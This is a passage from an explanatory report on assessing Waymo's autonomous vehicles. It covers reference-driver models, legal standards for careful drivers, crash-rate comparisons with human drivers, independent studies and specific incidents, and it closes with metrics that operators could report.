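Kusano and colleagues also checked the list against 419 collisions, simulated from test drives to see what would have happened if the human supervisor had not taken over. The scenarios did not cover 106 of them, about a quarter, and 46 of these involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added scenarios for the missing ones. The 35 groups are not weighted by how often each kind of emergency happens, so this test, unlike the Driving Intelligence Test, does not produce a crash rate.

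### The Reference Driver of June 2026

NIEON mainly predicts when a driver would react. In June 2026, Waymo announced a fuller model called the Reference Driver, or ReD, which also simulates what the driver expects, which way they swerve and how they change their mind. Waymo uses ReD to assess how well its vehicles avoid crashes. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind it, including the junction experiment mentioned in the section on drivers.

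Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, holds that people act so that what they observe matches what they expect and prefer. A driver prefers to make progress in their own lane without harsh braking or a crash. The model scores each possible plan by its expected free energy. A plan scores lower, which is better, if its likely results match these preferences or if it would give the driver useful information.

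*Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) had already used this approach to model drivers who pass an object that might hide a pedestrian, or who glance between the road and a phone. Moving forward can bring the driver closer to the destination and give a better view, and the score counts both. But that model would have reacted faster than people do in an emergency, so the new one adds human delays and limits.

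1. **See.** The simulated driver perceives another car by the size of its image and how fast the image grows. Growth below a threshold goes unnoticed, so a distant car can brake for a while before the driver realises.
2. **Predict.** The driver imagines many possible paths for the other car and favours those that follow the rules. Once the other car breaks a rule, rule-breaking paths become more plausible.
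3. **Accumulate surprise.** The worse the current plan looks, the faster surprise builds up. The driver keeps to the plan until the total reaches a threshold.
4. **Replan.** The driver compares a limited number of new plans and takes the best one, which may be far from ideal.
5. **Act.** Moving the foot from one pedal to the other takes 0.2 s.

In one simulation, two cars were travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 s apart, when the one in front braked hard. The driver behind needed 0.6 s to notice, another 0.6 s to abandon the old plan and 0.2 s to reach the brake. In those 1.4 s, the car behind travelled 21 m.

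Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two kinds of emergency and then tried it on a third without changes.

| Emergency | Human data | Where the model agreed | Where it differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car in front brakes | Pooled results on reaction time, and braking in real driving | Slower reactions with longer gaps, and harder braking in more urgent cases | It crashed at gaps of 0.5 s, which the human data do not cover |
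| An oncoming car crosses into the lane | 21 or 22 people for each of three versions, in a simulator in Leeds | Which way people swerved, and the version in which most of them crashed | In one version it steered at least half a second later than people |
| A car turns right into the lane without yielding | 26 people for each of two versions, in a simulator in Canada | Typical reaction times within about 0.2 s | Slightly fewer crashes in the harder version, where about a tenth of the people never reacted |

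The researchers then removed the model's parts one at a time. Without the gradual build-up of surprise, the model reacted much too quickly and avoided every crash in the harder version of the junction scenario, where people often crashed. Without the expectation that others follow the rules, it avoided nearly every crash, which suggests that people crash in this situation partly because they trust the other driver to yield. In the worst version of the oncoming-car emergency, the simulated driver crashed in 82% of runs, which fell to 52% when it could consider ten times as many plans.

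This realism makes ReD a good model of human behaviour, but a debatable standard for a vehicle to meet. Waymo describes ReD as a benchmark for a careful and competent driver, yet the model reproduces the failures of ordinary participants in a simulator, so a vehicle that crashed in 82% of those runs would match it. That could still be fair if nobody could do better, but the version with more plans shows that better responses existed.

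The published comparisons of the model with people cover only encounters with a single vehicle, and none includes a pedestrian. Schumann and colleagues say that the model's perception suits objects straight ahead and needs additions for somebody who moves into the road from the side. The model also assumes that the other road user does not react.

Four of the seven researchers work at Waymo and the other three at Delft University of Technology, so Waymo helped to build a model that helps to assess its own vehicles. Waymo has already used a reference driver in its own defence, after one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica. Outsiders can check the model because Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, but they can't check the scenarios and results of its internal assessments in the same way.

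### Careful and competent drivers in law

The phrase comes from criminal law. In Britain, careless driving means driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and a court applies that test to one person after the event. Regulators of autonomous vehicles have to apply it to software in advance.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. In June 2025, the government said it would bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the standard is law in late 2026 but is not yet used to decide which vehicles may drive themselves.

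UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on motorway-type roads but a person must be ready to take over. The system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. To show what counts as preventable, the regulation includes models of a competent and careful driver. When a car cuts in, one modelled driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk, then another 0.75 s to start braking. At 100 km/h, the driver's car travels 32 m in those 1.15 s. Unlike NIEON, this driver takes equally long whether the danger appears abruptly or gradually. UN regulators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, with a vote planned for June 2026.

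Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman independently tested the regulation's two driver models in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (2024). They simulated how each model would have responded in 38 real near-crashes from an American study of everyday driving, all involving a car cutting in. One model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three cases where they had not. The other braked much earlier than the drivers, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. An approval test based on the first model would therefore be too lenient, and one based on the second too strict. The researchers conclude that the models need substantial improvement before regulations use them.

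Under the international standard ISO 34502, which Kusano and colleagues quote, a developer can likewise require the vehicle to prevent any accident that a model of a competent and careful driver would prevent. The quoted wording doesn't specify how careful that driver is. A model of the typical attentive driver responds more slowly than about half of attentive drivers, and one that matches the quickest tenth is a much harder test. Waymo makes that choice itself when it adjusts NIEON's response time.

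### Avoiding other people's conflicts and not starting new ones

Reference drivers measure how well a vehicle escapes a danger that someone else creates. Collision Avoidance Testing has only that purpose, and *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, 2026) keeps the same scope. A vehicle could pass and still endanger others, because the test never lets it create the danger.

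Suppose an autonomous vehicle waits in a side road and needs 3.2 s to cross the near lane. It pulls out when a car travelling at 50 km/h is 32 m away. If the car's driver responds at once, they need to brake at 2.4 m/s² to let the vehicle clear the lane. If they respond a second later, they need to brake at 5.1 m/s², which is hard braking. Drivers will usually manage this, so counting collisions would not reveal the problem.

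Liu and colleagues distinguish a vehicle's reactions to danger from its interactive behaviour, which includes how often it puts itself in danger. A vehicle that lingers in another driver's blind spot risks a cut-in, and one that stops abruptly risks being hit from behind. The Driving Intelligence Test can detect both because the simulated drivers respond to the vehicle and the test counts crashes however they begin. Collision Avoidance Testing leaves out crashes in which the vehicle swerves or stops to avoid one road user and another hits it. Kusano and colleagues explain that including these crashes would require estimating how other people behave. They list other methods that Waymo uses before release, including simulated drives over large amounts of recorded road data.

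An assessor can also apply the surprise measure to the vehicle itself. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues suggest judging both human and autonomous drivers by how predictable they are to others. For the vehicle in the side road, the assessor would record how surprising its move was and how hard the other driver had to brake, then compare both with what human drivers do at the same junction. The comparison depends on how the simulated driver reacts when a vehicle behaves oddly, such as by stopping for no visible reason, and recordings of ordinary traffic contain few examples of that.

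## Judging the vehicle's interactions on public roads

Before release, the vehicle interacts with simulated people. Afterward, it encounters real pedestrians and drivers every day, and the worst encounters end up in crash reports. These reports can show whether a fleet hurts people more or less often than human drivers do, but they contain much less information about who yielded to whom or about crashes that someone else prevented by braking.

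### What a crash rate measures

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven, and both numbers are hard to compare between autonomous vehicles and human drivers. Since 2021, NHTSA has required American operators to report crashes under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025, the order covered almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers report far less. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that damage only property go unreported to the police.

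Raw collision counts make autonomous vehicles look worse than they are. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo has reported with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed no vehicle's speed by more than 1 mph. Most human drivers would not call the police about such minor collisions.

An operator counts its own vehicles that crash, so the fair human figure is crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. If two drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. In the United States in 2022, there were 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but only 1.9 crashes per million miles. Comparing an operator's figure with the second number makes the operator look much worse than it is.

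Crash rates usually ignore fault. In Miami Beach in July 2026, a Waymo vehicle had stopped when another car made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into the front of the Waymo. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report of the crash, which federal data list as one in which a cyclist was seriously injured. Including such cases is fair because human drivers also get hit while stopped, but it means the rate can't show who misjudged whom.

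### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Waymo publishes the largest set of figures. By the end of June 2026 its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the same areas. It covers passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the figure for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that go unreported.

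| Crashes with an injury | Average human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| All injury crashes | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79–85% |
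| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts in the last two rows are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals apply the Poisson method, which is standard for counts, to the Waymo column and treat the human column as exact. They reflect only random variation, so any error in the human benchmark would add uncertainty.

Even the low end of the interval for pedestrians is a very large reduction. If human drivers reported every injury crash, the benchmark's 32% correction for unreported crashes would be unnecessary. The human figure for pedestrians would then fall from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's 7 would still be 89% lower.

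The results have also changed little as mileage has grown nearly fivefold. At 56.7 million miles, Waymo (2025) reported reductions of 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists and 96% for intersections.

The reduction in intersection crashes is weaker evidence about negotiation than it looks. In 2025, Waymo credited it largely to its vehicles' ability to detect and respond to drivers who run red lights, which is about avoiding other drivers' mistakes rather than settling who goes first. A vehicle that waited for very long gaps in traffic would also have few intersection crashes, but it would annoy the drivers behind it.

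Rear-end crashes fell least. They make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of those in the human benchmark.

In September 2026, Waymo subtracted 182 from 1,023 and claimed that at least 841 people had avoided injury, assuming at least one injured person per crash. The "at least" is too strong because the same subtraction gives about 514 without the correction for unreported crashes.

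### What independent researchers found

The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the operators' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and settled disagreements by majority or discussion. They classified 22% of the 736 crashes as reportable or possibly reportable.

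Waymo vehicles with no driver had 64 police-reported crash involvements over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. The Waymo rate was 1.3 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.1.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but that figure means almost nothing because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which average human drivers would have had about two crashes.

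San Francisco is harder to explain, since Waymo's own data show 90% fewer injury crashes there. The IIHS figure covers all reportable crashes, while Waymo's covers only those with injuries. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the IIHS figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. Teoh and colleagues also compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars operate. Waymo's choice seems better for this city, though the size of the gap shows how much the benchmark matters.

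Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo vehicles rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The second reduction, though much smaller, is evidence against the idea that autonomous vehicles brake so oddly that people hit them more often than they hit human-driven vehicles.

Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares types of crashes instead. Jang used a language model to sort the operators' crash descriptions into federal crash types, then compared the mix with that of police-reported human crashes from 2021 to 2024. This method covers every operator but cannot show whether any of them crashes more or less often.

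Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. Turning left across oncoming traffic is one of the hardest maneuvers to negotiate, and a vehicle that waits for long gaps would produce this pattern. But the language model's coding of this crash type is hard to check, and one of Jang's tests that didn't use that coding was inconclusive.

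Jang's most revealing numbers concern what the automated vehicle was doing at the moment of impact.

| Type of crash | Automated vehicle was stationary | Human-driven vehicle in the same position was stationary |
|---|---|---|
| Sideswipe between vehicles going the same way | 65% | 6% |
| One vehicle turns into the other's path | 42% | 5% |
| Straight paths cross | 20% | 0.4% |

In many of these crashes, someone drove into an automated vehicle that had already stopped. Jang's data are equally consistent with the vehicle stopping sensibly for a reckless driver and with it stopping halfway through a junction where nobody expected it.

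Operators' descriptions may not establish which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the language model, which read only the operator's text, reached the same result in just 7. Jang therefore used the damage records to identify the striking vehicle.

### Objections to the comparison

The average for human drivers includes drunk, tired and distracted ones, and Streetsblog USA calls it far too low a bar. If a sober, attentive driver had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to 64% against that driver.

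Waymo replies that nobody has good figures for how many miles unimpaired people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate, and that comparing its cars with the average driver shows the effect of adding them to today's traffic. The Governors Highway Safety Association's statement *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* makes a related point, that people have expected these vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' safety record. The average driver is a reasonable benchmark for a city deciding whether to allow the vehicles, but a poor one for judging whether a developer has done enough to make them safe.

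Some studies use tougher benchmarks. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as the benchmark. Waymo had a lower crash rate than those drivers, but Cruise, a rival operator that has since closed its robotaxi service, had a significantly higher one. Waymo's results therefore can't be assumed to apply to other operators.

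Analysts caution that the vehicles drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's weighting by district partly addresses this limitation by comparing like with like within each city, but it doesn't adjust for time of day. The five cities also have almost no snow.

The earlier studies passed peer review but came from Waymo itself, as TechSpot notes, which is a fair reason for concern. Waymo responds that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis, and the IIHS result supports this response because it agrees with the earlier findings. But Waymo still supplies both the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes.

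Empty vehicles also complicate comparisons of crash severity. Jang found nobody aboard in 52% of driverless crashes, and having fewer people in the car to hurt accounted for about 42% of the difference in severity between automated and human crashes. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its crashes with an airbag deployment are also down 82%. The objection hardly matters for injuries to pedestrians and cyclists hit by the car.

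Severe crashes are still too rare to support firm conclusions. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on three crashes, and the company does not publish a separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so about three deaths would be expected if average drivers covered Waymo's distance.

A single terrible crash can also matter more than average performance. Teoh and colleagues note that Uber's self-driving programme ended after a test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise's ended after one of its vehicles dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path.

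### What crash rates leave out

Crash rates do not count near misses, such as when a cyclist swerves onto the pavement to avoid an autonomous vehicle that has pulled out. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo vehicle, such as when it stops abruptly and two cars collide behind it. This treats Waymo and human-driven vehicles alike, because police records also leave out human-driven vehicles that were not touched, but it omits a kind of harm that hesitant vehicles might cause.

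Cities encounter more of these problems than crash databases record. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that drew on government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos. CNN documented hundreds of incidents in which Waymo vehicles allegedly failed to yield to pedestrians, entered construction zones, drove into floods or obstructed emergency crews. San Francisco residents reported close calls with schoolchildren, crossing guards and people in wheelchairs. Officials there told CNN that police officers often have to deal with stalled robotaxis, and city leaders in Austin said Waymo vehicles had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026.

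Many Waymo vehicles also stopped in place during a power cut across San Francisco in December 2025. When traffic lights go dark, drivers have to work out among themselves who goes first at each junction, so the power cut tested that skill city-wide.

Waymo told CNN that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is probably true, but there could still be a real problem. If Waymo's cars failed to yield once every 100,000 miles, they would have done so about 2,700 times in 271 million miles. The count of seven pedestrian injuries might be no higher, because most people would jump back in time. Complaints can't show the true rate either, because few people file them. Arizona legislators proposed making companies report near misses, but the bill failed.

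Some failures involve neither a crash nor a near miss. On 20 September 2026 a driverless Waymo drove through a Denver street market while vendors were setting up, though nobody was hurt. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo vehicle drove through the South Pearl Street Farmers Market* gives two accounts of how it got in. The organisers said it went around the barricades, while a local television station reported that it followed a vendor's vehicle past barricades that people had moved aside. In the second account, the car copied a driver who was allowed into the market when it was not.

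### Long gaps at all-way stops

Junctions where every driver has to stop are a good place to watch vehicles negotiate. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, studied them in recordings published by Waymo and Lyft. Waymo's covered about 570 hours in six cities, and Lyft's more than 1,000 hours in Palo Alto. The researchers found the junctions by searching the maps for clusters of stop signs, then measured post-encroachment time, time to collision and the hardest braking each encounter required.

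Researchers had to raise their limit on post-encroachment time from 5 s to 10 s because automated vehicles left such long gaps. The usual limit would have excluded the encounters in which the automated vehicle was most hesitant, making its driving look more human than it was.

Long gaps reduce the number of cars that can get through a junction. If each car takes 3 s to clear it and the next enters 2 s later, 12 cars get through in a minute, compared with five or six if the next enters 8 s later. Rahmani and colleagues also warn that automated vehicles' caution can put human drivers in unexpected and possibly unsafe situations. However, human drivers behaved more consistently around automated vehicles than around each other.

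Waymo's and Lyft's vehicles behaved differently, so a model fitted to one company's vehicles would misdescribe the other's. The data are also old: since they were collected, Lyft has sold its self-driving unit (in 2021) and Waymo's software has changed a great deal.

Field studies disagree about how people adapt to automated vehicles. In a Dutch experiment that Rahmani and colleagues cite, drivers sometimes merged abruptly in front of a car they took to be automated. Other researchers found that only people who trusted the technology drove closer behind automated vehicles. Another group doubts much of this evidence because it comes from the automated vehicle's own sensors, which capture only the drivers who happen to be nearby. The 2026 field experiment on cut-ins, described earlier, avoided some of that problem by staging the encounters, and it found smaller gaps in front of the autonomous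 vehicle.

### Incidents and what went wrong in them

In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. In the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, with more than five times the kinetic energy.

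If both brake at 8 m/s², the human model starts braking about 2 m, or roughly a quarter of a second, later than the car did. The car's earlier braking is an advantage, but the comparison begins only when the child appears, with both presumably going 17 mph. At 10 mph, the same human model stops before reaching the child. The car braked well, but it is unclear whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph past parked cars near a school.

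In August 2026 a two-year-old fell while crossing a San Francisco street with her father, Ben Fisher. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler*, reports that Fisher saw a Waymo start moving from a stop sign as the child stumbled, and pushed her stroller between her and the car. The car stopped about 13 feet (4 m) away. Fisher believes she could easily have been killed. Waymo says the car had detected both of them and had already stopped before Fisher stepped in.

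Both could be right about what they knew. A car that has just pulled away at 10 mph can stop in about 1.3 m, so the child may never have been in danger. Fisher noticed that the car was displaying a pedestrian-yield signal but did not wait to see whether it would stop, and no parent would have waited. The car's movement had not made its intention clear, and a display could not make up for that in a second or two.

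Also in August 2026, a driver in Denver rear-ended a Waymo that the company said was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver for following too closely, according to Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. Maxwell, citing CBS News, describes an unoccupied Waymo that stopped suddenly in the middle of the street and set off a chain reaction among three human-driven vehicles.

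Here the vehicle had two interactions at once and settled only one. The citation assigns legal fault, but whether the stop was reasonable depends on how early and how hard the car braked and where the pedestrian was, all of which its sensors would have recorded.

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing. In the autumn of 2025, Austin's school district reported that Waymo vehicles had driven past such buses about 20 times, some of them after the company had updated its software. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December; the recall was a software correction filed with NHTSA. The rule is clear, so the vehicles failed to apply it rather than misreading a subtle cue. No child was hit, and Austin's injury rate did not reflect these violations.

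Waymo's later recall of nearly 4,000 vehicles, after several drove into floodwater in 2026, had nothing to do with other road users.

### What an assessor should ask an operator to report

- **Miles driven**, by city, type of road and time of day, with and without a human driver. IIHS could calculate a rate for one company only, because the others did not publish this.
- **Every crash with the vehicle's speed over the last ten seconds.** The description should come with measurements, since Jang's results suggest that the operator's wording colours how readers assign roles.
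- **How hard others had to brake or swerve**, compared with human drivers at the same places. The operator could calculate this from its vehicles' sensor records.
- **Failures to yield**, as a share of the encounters in which a pedestrian, cyclist or school bus had priority. Complaints provide a check on this number but can't replace it.
- **Hesitation**: waiting times at all-way stops, false starts, and gaps longer than most human drivers leave.
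- **Stops in a live lane**, with their length, cause and any emergency vehicle they delayed, and how often the vehicle needed remote help to get through a junction.
- **The assumptions behind any reference driver**, including its starting speed. The operator should also run the model at the speed a cautious driver would have chosen.
- **What changed after each incident**, and whether the same failure happened again on the new software.
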